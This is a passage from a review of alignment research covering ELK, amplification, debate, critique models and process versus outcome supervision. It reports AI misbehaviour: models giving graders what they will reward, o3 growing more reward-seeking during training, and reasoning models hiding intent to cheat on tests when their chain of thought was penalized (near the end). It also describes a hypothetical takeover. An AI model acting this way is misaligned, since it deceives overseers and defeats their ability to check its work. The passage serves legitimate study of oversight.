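| What will my bank statement show? | How much money do I really have? |
| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Does this part have damage that is hard to see? |
| How will the senators vote? | What alliances have they formed? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is it correct? |

Suppose the developers try to train the Alice model to describe Alice's thoughts anyway. They can't reward true answers, so they reward answers that are consistent and plausible. Two different models would do well. One translates its representation of Alice's mind into words, and the other gives whatever answer it predicts its trainers will like best. Christiano called the second model's behavior the instrumental policy. It may be simpler to learn, because a capable model is already good at predicting accessible facts such as what its trainers like, whereas the honest model needs new machinery for putting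 its representation into words. The instrumental policy also scores at least as well as the honest model, and better whenever the truth looks slightly wrong to the person grading.

Christiano saw one possible weakness in the instrumental policy. It has to determine what is true and then select what to say, so an honest policy might take less computation. But he didn't know how to use this. Developers who selected for low computation instead of simplicity might end up with less capable models.

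People could respond by ignoring whatever they can't check. Christiano compared this to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured numbers. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience and its research would stop, because the effects on those numbers would appear too late. An AI system pursuing a measurable long-term goal, by contrast, could use all of its knowledge, including what people can't check. He thought this put people at a disadvantage, because they need human flourishing in particular to be accessible, while a dangerous system can pursue any accessible goal that rewards gaining influence.

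Shah was less sure that the problem was specific to inaccessible facts. Many alignment plans already assume that human reasoning stays reliable when extended over very long periods, and he thought AI systems could well inherit that property. The main danger would then be a system applying good reasoning to the wrong goal. Another reader objected to the second part of the definition. Even if a model answers correctly about facts nobody can check, people can't distinguish it from a model that answers incorrectly, so they have no reason to trust it.

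Christiano concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a complete solution on its own. Eventually an amplified overseer would need some fact that its reasoning never produced, and a model distilled from that overseer would never learn to state it. Still, in the same post he called iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy available.

### Translating from Klingon

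He made the problem more concrete that September in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*. In his example, developers have plenty of text in English and in an alien language, Klingon, but no translations and no bilingual speakers. They train a language model on both, and it becomes fluent in each. In some sense it knows what the Klingon sentences mean. The problem is how to train it to explain them in English as well as it can.

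Human feedback fails because a person who knows no Klingon can't judge between two translations. Debate doesn't help much. If one debater says that "qapla" means great success and the other says it means minor success, the evidence is scattered over every passage that uses the word. To interpret a passage, the debaters have to agree about the other words in it, which may be just as hard. They may not even be able to cite the passages, just as a Spanish speaker can't list all the sentences from which they learned a particular word.

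An overseer who works with small pieces is poorly placed to use evidence spread thinly across many passages. Suppose that 1,000 independent passages each favor "great success" by odds of 1.01 to 1. One passage moves a judge from 50 percent to 50.2 percent, and twenty move the judge to about 55 percent. All 1,000 together give odds of roughly 21,000 to 1. A network trained on all the passages may have absorbed their combined evidence, while a judge who has read only twenty is still close to guessing.

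In principle, a large enough tree of questions could cover all the data and add up the evidence. Around 2016 Christiano hoped that this kind of learning could happen inside the tree. He later described the main obstacle as the intermediate results, such as summary statistics from each half of the data. There are too many for the distilled model to memorize, and recomputing them for each new question would take too much computation.

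Developers could hire graders who know more, but this helps only as long as some person has the knowledge. Christiano expected models to surpass human knowledge by searching over plans, or by writing code and learning what works. If such a model has an intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money, its user can either ignore the advice and fall behind competitors, or follow it with no oversight except waiting for the results.

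### Imitative generalization

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposed a way around the obstacle. Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), and imitative generalization became the usual name. The method is to search for background knowledge that people would find plausible and that would let them explain the data, then have people use it on new cases.

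Let D be a set of questions x with known answers y, and let z be a body of background knowledge, for instance a long text. The scheme looks for

z* = argmax over z of [ log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z) ],

where the sum runs over all the pairs (x, y) in D. Prior(z) is how likely people think z is before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to the answer y if they took z as true. The formula is ordinary Bayesian updating, except that human judgments supply both the prior and the likelihoods.

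In Barnes's example, the task is to recognize breeds of dog, and the people labelling the photographs don't know the breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs happens to be standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A network trained in the usual way might learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky", a rule that works perfectly on the labelled photographs but fails on the huskies on grass.

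Suppose there are 100 labelled photographs, and that people who follow either of two instructions would give each correct label a probability of 0.9. The numbers here are invented, but they show what the formula does:

| Instruction z | Fit to the data | Prior | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 100 × log 0.9 = −10.5 | log 0.001 = −6.9 | −17.4 |
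| A husky is a picture with a white lower half | 100 × log 0.9 = −10.5 | log 0.000001 = −13.8 | −24.4 |

The two instructions fit the data equally well, so the prior determines which one is chosen. People know that a breed's name normally depends on the dog, not the ground. They then label the new photographs using the chosen instruction, and a final model learns from their labels.

People would take too long to read millions of candidate texts, so models learn to imitate both human judgments. The models only have to imitate people on the kinds of questions they trained on, because people, helped by z*, decide how the lessons of the old data apply to the new data. But Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's post, described a model that behaves well on the N questions in training but gives a catastrophic answer with a probability of one in 10N. Such a model would probably get through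 training unnoticed. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees only good average behavior and needs some other defense against such rare failures.

This scheme still uses amplification, to help people work with z. For a hard subject, z might be too long for anyone to read before answering each question. Christiano therefore proposed using amplification or debate to produce the two judgments in the formula. Two models could argue about what z implies for a given case, each citing a few lines, and the judge would not have to understand the rest. If even writing z down is impractical, another model can generate whichever part somebody asks for. The amplified overseer then only has to judge how plausible a proposed explanation is and what follows from it, rather than discover what the data show.

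Christiano wrote that this left him more optimistic than he had been a month earlier, but two difficulties with z remained. First, searching for z has to be nearly as easy as training a network directly, or the method won't be competitive, and nobody had a good way to search over long texts. Second, it is unclear whether words can express the knowledge at all. When a reader of the Klingon post suggested asking the model for a dictionary, Christiano replied that a person with a Spanish dictionary is a mediocre translator.

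Barnes described an alternative in which z is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then run the parts they can't follow and read the notes. But the notes have to be true, and a network whose snow detector was labeled "husky detector" would fit the data just as well. To catch the error, people would have to notice that ears and fur made no difference to the detector's output. Christiano came to think that z would probably have to be about the size of a network's weights and look much like them, which may be "just a reframing of the original problem".

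### The guarded vault

Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). That December, ARC published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which made the problem precise with a story about a vault.

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's main component is a *predictor*, a network that takes the current camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. That sequence may protect the diamond, or it may let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a picture of a diamond.

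If somebody has put a screen in front of the camera, and the predictor correctly predicts from this that the camera will show a diamond, then information about the screen must be somewhere inside the network. So the developers attach a second output, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in English. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that its answers will also be truthful in the other cases.

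Two reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond inside the predictor and puts it into words. The *human simulator* looks at the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would conclude. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they would answer as follows:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
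|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only cases like those in the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so the data don't favor the direct translator. If the labellers are ever fooled, the data favor the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes they do.

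Christiano and his co-authors worked through proposed solutions as a game. A "builder" suggests a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which that training would yield a reporter that lies about a plain fact. For simplicity, they usually assumed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator then has to fill in the human's variables, such as "location of the diamond", from the predictor's, which might describe what is at each point in space.

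### Why better-informed people are not enough

One proposal was to get labels from somebody who knows more than the camera shows. A trusted person would operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses one of them, but the observers think of only a few others and see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates these observers will get the case wrong. One that imitates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses will get it right, but it will still miss any trick that depends on physics no person knows.

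The next proposal was to teach people the physics, with help from AIs that do research and explain it honestly. Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling were possible ways to train these helpers. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work as well as anyone could hope, and set aside problems like obfuscated arguments. The helpers improve people's understanding of the world as far as they can, and an operator uses that understanding to stage and label more sophisticated thefts.

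The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, may learn some things with less computation than science needs. Science builds knowledge out of steps that people understand, while gradient descent keeps any change that improves the predictions. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but training a model that could also explain *why* a particular protein folds as it does might take much more computation. If the helpers have only about as much computation as was used to train the predictor, the predictor may contain knowledge that they never manage to teach anyone. A reporter that imitates the best-informed person they can produce would then pass every test but fail to report a theft that relied on that knowledge.

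This objection is narrower than it first appears. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, a LessWrong post from August 2022, observed that the report's only counterexample to these methods is that they might cost more than building an AI system the ordinary way. The owner of a priceless diamond might pay the difference, but Christiano had insisted on competitiveness from the beginning. Whether most developers would pay depends on whether the extra cost is 10 percent or a factor of a thousand. He and his co-authors showed that the gap could exist, which was all their research method required, but they did not estimate its size.

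Imitative generalization avoids this trap because it searches directly for the best background knowledge instead of waiting for science to find it. Its weakness is what the report called ontology mismatch. The best z might not mention diamonds or thieves at all, and might instead describe the room as atoms or in terms of things people have no words for. Anyone who learned to use it could predict the footage and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there. Christiano and his co-authors compared this to receiving the source code of our own universe from aliens who were simulating it. People might recognize themselves in the running program, perhaps within a few years, but a solution to ELK has to give them a way to know that they have matched the right part of the code to the right thing.

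### Penalties and prizes

If no data could separate the reporters, perhaps something about how they compute their answers could. The report tried several penalties, each of which makes the human simulator's work harder and each of which the breaker could get around:

| Penalize a reporter that... | Why this might favor the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| is complex | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, translation is more complex still |
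| uses a lot of computation | The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Simulating a person may be cheap on all the training questions |
| relies on late stages of the prediction | The simulator needs the finished footage | It may be clear early on that no person will notice the theft |
| works with many different predictors | The translator depends on the details of one predictor | The simulator can recognize its own predictor and give nonsense for any other |
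| gives answers that don't fit together across cases | The simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | A reporter can learn to pass the consistency checks |

The third failure involves a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the predictor can already work out what people will believe, but not yet whether the thief will take the diamond. So a reporter under pressure to answer early will say that the diamond is safe.

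Christiano and his co-authors were still hopeful. They weren't sure any fundamental difficulty was left, and some penalties seemed to defeat the simplest form of the counterexample. Christiano gave about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that would force the breaker to come up with something new. It advised entrants that better data would probably not be enough, and that a solution would have to look at the model's internal structure.

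*ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator's answers change when the true situation changes, even if the footage stays the same. The breaker's counterexample is a human simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person might believe, which makes its answers vary a lot without making them more truthful.

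Amplification also had a place in the larger plan that ELK was meant to complete. Christiano and his co-authors imagined an AI system called Cakey, which is trained to bake delicious cakes and eventually takes over the world to force people to rate its cakes highly. Their alternative starts with a search for instructions that would let an amplified human bake equally well. A solution to ELK would then connect the model of the world in those instructions, however strange, to things people care about. The amplified human would use that connection to score possible futures, and a new system would be trained on the scores. Christiano and his co-authors thought ELK contained much of the whole plan's difficulty.

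### Christiano's account of his change of mind

When a reader of Christiano's 2020 post on inaccessible information asked whether he had become more pessimistic about iterated amplification, he said no. He said the post was part of an effort to pin down the hardest cases for iterated amplification, which he suspected would be hard for every other approach too.

He gave a longer account in 2021, when someone asked how he decided that a failure story was good enough to send him back to designing algorithms. He replied that he considers a failure story plausible until something rules it out, and by that standard there had always been one. His optimism may have peaked while he was writing a post on ALBA, an early version of the scheme, but by the time he finished it he basically had a story about how ALBA could fail. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like iterated amplification might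 work without too many big changes.

By early 2018 he had decided that the method needed more fundamental additions. Most readers first heard of it that year, when the main paper came out. He discussed the issue with colleagues at OpenAI, mostly Irving, who he thought was never as worried.

He gave several reasons for having been slow to see it:

- In 2016 he had moved from theory to applied work, and his views mostly stopped changing. He knew plenty of people who thought the move was unreasonable at the time.
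- He did not yet know exactly what safety required. He had a vague idea that an overseer must know what the model knows, but had to work through many examples before he was confident about it.
- He thought the limit on very large trees, which Barnes's work on obfuscated arguments had brought out, should have been obvious in advance. There were too many things that might be broken to give each the attention it deserved.

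He had done applied work for a while to help get it going. He said his reason for returning to theory was "definitely not" that he now believed the algorithms weren't ready. The posts of 2020 and 2021 were largely an attempt to make public what he already thought.

In November 2021 another reader asked whether iterated amplification was still a current paradigm. Christiano called it a plausible algorithm for training superhuman systems, with limits to what it could reach and to the size of the trees it could use. He saw imitative generalization as continuous with it and based on very similar assumptions. He considered both to be training strategies rather than paradigms, and said he would keep replacing them as he found cases they couldn't handle.

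This is one person's recollection, but what he published at the time mostly supports it. He already called the research preliminary in his 2018 preface, and in the 2020 post he praised iterated amplification but denied that it was sufficient. He changed his mind about which problem was most worth his time. Few others were developing his plan, so for people who had organized their own work around it, the effect was much the same as if he had given it up.

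### The worst case and the likely case

Christiano attributed part of his difference with Irving to method. He said Irving had the more typical perspective of wanting something good enough to work in practice, while he himself looked for any case where a method would fail. ELK makes sense as a research program mainly to someone who shares Christiano's standard, since nobody had shown that a real model would behave like the human simulator.

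His first reason for the standard is that he fears running out of time. A method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could work for years and then fail soon after they become able to, with little warning and no replacement ready. His second reason is that researchers can test a training strategy on paper against an imaginary predictor much faster than they could build one, and can also study failures that existing models are too weak to show.

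According to the ELK report, people who expected alignment to work out in practice held one of two views. Some thought that honesty on easy questions would carry over to hard ones, an idea OpenAI later tested in its work on weak-to-strong generalization. Others thought that debate or recursive reward modeling would keep weaker systems safe long enough for them to help align stronger ones. Christiano said that recursive reward modeling might well fail only long after AI had fundamentally changed the situation, but he didn't want his own research to rely on that.

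He also still saw a use for the practical methods. In a written discussion in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, he listed iterated amplification among the concrete measures worth talking about. He described a simple arrangement in which one part of a network makes plans and another helps people judge them, with both learning from the same data. His own research was about the case where the planning part has implicit knowledge of some consequence of a plan that the judging part does not use when answering questions. On this description, ELK addresses the cases that ordinary assisted oversight misses.

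His case for the worst-case standard is strongest if AI abilities grow quickly, because then there is no time to learn from failures. The drawback is that a strategy can be rejected because of a scenario that will never occur. The breaker's case against amplification relied on a gap between science and gradient descent that nobody had measured, so a developer can't use the result to judge whether amplification would be adequate for the next model.

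### From reporters to heuristic arguments

After the contest, ARC followed its own advice and concentrated on the internal structure of models. In late 2022 it published work on heuristic arguments. Like proofs, these derive a conclusion about a mathematical object step by step, but they may assume that two things are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. For example, about one in 14 numbers near a million is prime. If primality were independent, *n* and *n* + 2 would both be prime about once in 190 cases. Noticing that *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is an odd prime doubles the estimate. Considering divisibility by 3, 5 and so on adjusts it again.

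A trained network is also a mathematical object, so in principle a heuristic argument could explain why it predicts an undisturbed diamond in ordinary cases. If it later predicts one and that explanation no longer accounts for the prediction, something unusual is happening and people can reject the plan. Nobody has to translate the network's concepts into human ones, which avoids the ontology mismatch. But the method needs explanations of very large networks, found automatically and with a reasonable amount of computation, and ARC had no way to produce them when it proposed the idea. The method also doesn't require a person to split up a question, so by this stage ARC's main research had little in common with iterated amplification except its purpose.

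### Does training favor the grader?

Christiano's 2020 argument predicts that training can push a model toward saying whatever scores best. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this tendency directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more.

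This is evidence for the worry. Both reporters in the vault story fit the training data equally well, so the report had to leave open which one training would produce. In o3, further ordinary training moved the model toward what the grader would reward and away from what the people it was supposed to serve wanted.

The work by Højmark and colleagues doesn't show that o3 behaves like a human simulator. They had to supply the conflicting beliefs, and following a grader's wishes is different from concealing a fact that no grader could check. A human simulator could also arise in a model that has no notion of a grader, just from copying human labels closely. A direct test of ELK needs questions whose answers the model and the researchers know but the people supplying the labels do not.

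### Where Christiano stood in 2026

Christiano went on to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and by November he was again head of ARC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" as one reason he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

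Two months later he discussed the technical prospects with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly, will help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, so he presumably doesn't think that ARC or anyone else has solved ELK in the worst case. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. In 2021 he and his co-authors had attributed a similar hope to other people, and they had wanted a worst-case solution so that nobody would have to depend on that hope.

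## Decomposition and assisted feedback at the AI laboratories

While Christiano was moving towards eliciting latent knowledge, his colleagues at OpenAI were testing parts of iterated amplification on real language models. Their methods only had to improve on ordinary human feedback, not withstand every imaginable counterexample. Some of what they tried became normal practice, though usually without the features meant to let human oversight grow along with the models.

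### Summarizing a novel in pieces

OpenAI came closest to running amplification on a realistic task with *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), which trained a model to summarize entire novels. Christiano co-authored the paper and managed the team with Jan Leike, who had earlier proposed recursive reward modeling at DeepMind. The books averaged more than 100,000 words. A person can judge a summary of a book that long only after reading it, which took OpenAI's labelers over 12 hours. The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, far less than a whole book.

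A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one. The program joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group, which left about 20 summaries. Two more rounds usually produced a single summary of the book. The same model wrote the summaries at every level. Its input also included as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit, to provide context from earlier in the story.

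Wu and colleagues trained the model on one node of the tree at a time. A labeler saw the text to be summarized and either wrote a summary or chose the better of two written by the model. The model first learned to imitate the labelers' summaries. The researchers then trained a reward model on the choices and used reinforcement learning to train the summarizing model to score higher. They treated each node as a separate task, so the quality of the final summary did not affect the reward for summaries lower in the tree.

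This made feedback more than 50 times faster than having someone read a book and summarize it. But labelers compared each summary only with the text it directly summarized. If that text was itself a bad summary, a faithful summary of it could still get a high rating. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid. That would have been closer to amplification, but they decided against it because of the model's short context window and the extra work for labelers.

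The main test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15 percent. Human summaries sometimes got a 5 or 6 too, but were much better on average.

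The model's summaries often read like lists of events. In one summary of Barack Obama's memoir, by a version trained only to imitate labelers, a woman named Laura with breast cancer appears between a remark about brutal politics and a sentence about oil supplies. She presumably mattered in her own passage, but the summary doesn't explain who she is. The model also mistook an invitation to dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal. It was given only the passage in which somebody asks for a character's hand, and not the rest of the chapter, which makes the meaning clear. Ought's judges had the same trouble with the film review whose "high-school activists" turned out to be adults. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries could miss themes built from many small details, such as a slowly growing resentment, because each detail may be too minor to survive the first round of summarizing.

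Mistakes also accumulated from the lower levels of the tree to the higher ones. Labelers gave whole-book summaries lower ratings than summaries at any single level. Training on the whole tree did no better than training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. This is discouraging for amplification, which depends on training continuing to help at higher levels, but one unexplained failure with a large, poorly tuned model is not much evidence either way.

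Wu and colleagues described their method as a type of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They kept the tree of small tasks and the use of models to help people supervise the larger ones. They left out distillation because a model that went straight from book to summary would have needed a far longer memory, and because most of the computing already went into the lowest level. The experiment therefore did not test the full loop. Because the split was fixed, nobody had to decide how to divide a question, which Ought's participants had found very hard.

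### Models that find flaws

OpenAI's next experiment did not break tasks into a tree of subtasks, but it still used a model to assist human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to point out flaws in short summaries. William Saunders had worked on the film-review experiment at Ought before joining OpenAI. In one example, the task is to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that it is set in a video game, since the king is "Minecraft Steve".

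Labelers looked for flaws in summaries written by the model, honest summaries by other labelers, and summaries that labelers had deliberately made misleading. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by the model, which they could adopt or edit. The labelers who saw critiques found about 50 percent more flaws in roughly the same time.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
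| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques of misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The last two rows are the most informative. People shown a list of critiques might accept bad ones, so Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries which flaws they had planted and which other critiques were fair. The labelers had become better at spotting deception, and their critiques were valid about as often as before. But they still missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that took a person at most about ten minutes.

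Assistance of this kind works only if a model reports the flaws it detects. To test whether their model did, Saunders and colleagues had it write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing between them. One used the model's estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the other used its critiques, with a person judging how serious each criticism was. If the model could describe every flaw it detected, its critiques should lead to choices about as good as its estimates do.

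On summaries, the estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. Among the artificial tasks, the estimates did better on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The model might also have based its estimates on something other than flaws, such as a style of writing typical of careless labelers. With that reservation, the comparison was an early measurement of the problem that the ELK report had described six months before. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that critiques offer no way to deal with a problem the model can't put into words.

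They also did not train the summarizer on the improved ratings. They named such training as a possible next step, after which assistants could help people train other assistants, such as critics of critics. This would have been recursive reward modeling as Leike had proposed it.

OpenAI took the idea a little further in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback to find errors in code that ChatGPT had written. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al.) reports that reviewers preferred its critiques of naturally occurring bugs to those written by people in 63 percent of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real ones. The assistant was better than an unaided person at part of the job, which is the situation recursive reward modeling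 was designed for. But people rated the critic's work themselves, so the recursion stopped after one level.

### Rewarding the steps

In 2022, Ought argued that developers should supervise the process of reasoning instead of its outcome. A few months later, a DeepMind team that included Geoffrey Irving compared the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022). The team used a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems with whole-number answers.

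For outcome supervision, the model generated many solutions and learned from those that ended in the right answer. For process supervision, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The team also trained two types of reward model to choose the best of 96 attempts. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer will be right, while a process reward model predicts whether the steps so far are right. Training a process reward model requires someone to check the steps, so people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labelled steps.

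The team measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a bad step. They cared about the second measure because checking only the answer misses such mistakes.

| How the model was trained | How the best attempt was chosen | Wrong answers | Bad steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
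| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

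Outcome supervision produced correct answers nearly as often and needed much less human input, a few tokens per problem compared with hundreds for the written solutions. However, its correct answers were more often based on faulty reasoning. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes masks twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12.

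Surprisingly, the outcome reward model, which was trained only on final answers, agreed more often with human labels for individual steps (85 percent) than with its own training labels (77 percent). Uesato and colleagues suggested that recognizing a bad step is easier than working out the answer, which would explain why an outcome reward model could reduce bad steps almost as much as a process reward model. They warned against expecting the same result elsewhere. In arithmetic, a bad step usually makes the final answer wrong, but when a model is rated on user satisfaction, bad behavior may raise its rating.

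The figures for bad steps are also noisy. For the model in the first row, the rate is 7.9 percent counting only steps that both raters marked wrong, and 31.7 percent counting steps that at least one rater marked wrong.

OpenAI repeated the comparison on a larger scale. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected PRM800K, 800,000 labels for steps in GPT-4's solutions to competition problems. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), which used a sample of the dataset, reports that solutions had 7.7 steps on average and that about 11 percent of steps contained an error. Lightman and colleagues had a model generate up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and let a reward model choose one. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the outcome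 reward model and 69.6 percent for majority voting.

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of label differed. Process supervision again performed better. They pointed out that developers usually expect to give up some performance for a safer method, but here the safer method appeared to perform better. This was a good sign for competitiveness, though the experiment used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver.

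Process supervision kept amplification's idea that a person can oversee a long piece of work by judging small parts of it, but dropped the AI help that made the overseer stronger. The labelers had the reference answers and understood the mathematics, so they could judge the steps unaided. Uesato and colleagues expected this reliance on unaided human judgment to become a handicap. For example, a developer can train a chip-layout model by measuring the power consumption and area of its designs, but judging each step would take expert knowledge of chip design. The researchers thought process supervision could stay competitive in general only if people's understanding improved, and suggested amplification and debate as ways to improve it.

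### Step labels without people

Other researchers mostly tried to reduce the cost of labeling. *MM-PRM* (2025) notes that human labels are accurate but expensive and slow to collect, especially in subjects that require expertise. The usual substitute is to let the model continue from a step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets a score of 0.75. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used a tree search to gather these labels more efficiently.

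This saves money but weakens Ought's safety argument, because the label is a form of outcome supervision applied earlier. A step is now scored by whether it tends to lead to the right answer, so a strange step that nobody understands would score well if it did so reliably.

Formal proof offers a way around this in mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier to read proofs in ordinary language, using step labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The labels depend on whether a step is valid, and no person has to check each one. But this works only where a machine can check validity, which is true of few of the tasks amplification was meant for.

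### Why reasoning models returned to outcomes

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they learn to do so mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described its training methods in detail, including some that had failed.

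DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with simple rewards. One rule checked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or whether code passed its tests, and another checked the format, but nobody graded the reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71 percent during training.

The company had also tried process reward models, and gave several reasons for abandoning them:

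- In general reasoning it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct. Labels from models were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps.
- A model in training learns to exploit a learned reward model. Retraining the reward model to prevent this costs more computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used them. But it said they helped too little during large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. It added that its failures did not show that the approach could never work.

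Later work supports parts of this account. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using a learned model to judge steps brings back the opportunities for gaming the reward that checkable answers had removed. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing process reward models usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, the source of PRM800K's problems, and that they do worse than language models asked to criticize each step.

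DeepSeek's experience is what Ought's staff had expected. It also fits the rule proposed by Uesato and colleagues, to use outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback otherwise. Mathematics with known answers has such a measure, so outcome rewards worked better on problems for which nobody needed amplification. They provide no training signal for planning a transit system or a thirty-year policy, and developers still train models on such work with human judgment, learned reward models and written grading instructions.

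### Google's accidental experiment

Even in programming, a model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. Reasoning models often write down their plans to do this in their chain of thought, so developers can catch them by reading it, usually with another model. This gave developers a reason not to reward or punish the reasoning steps. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalized a model for thoughts about cheating on programming tasks, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

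Google found the same thing by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a run in which a penalty for shortcuts had unintentionally been allowed to affect the model's written reasoning. The details are in the company's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training:

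- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

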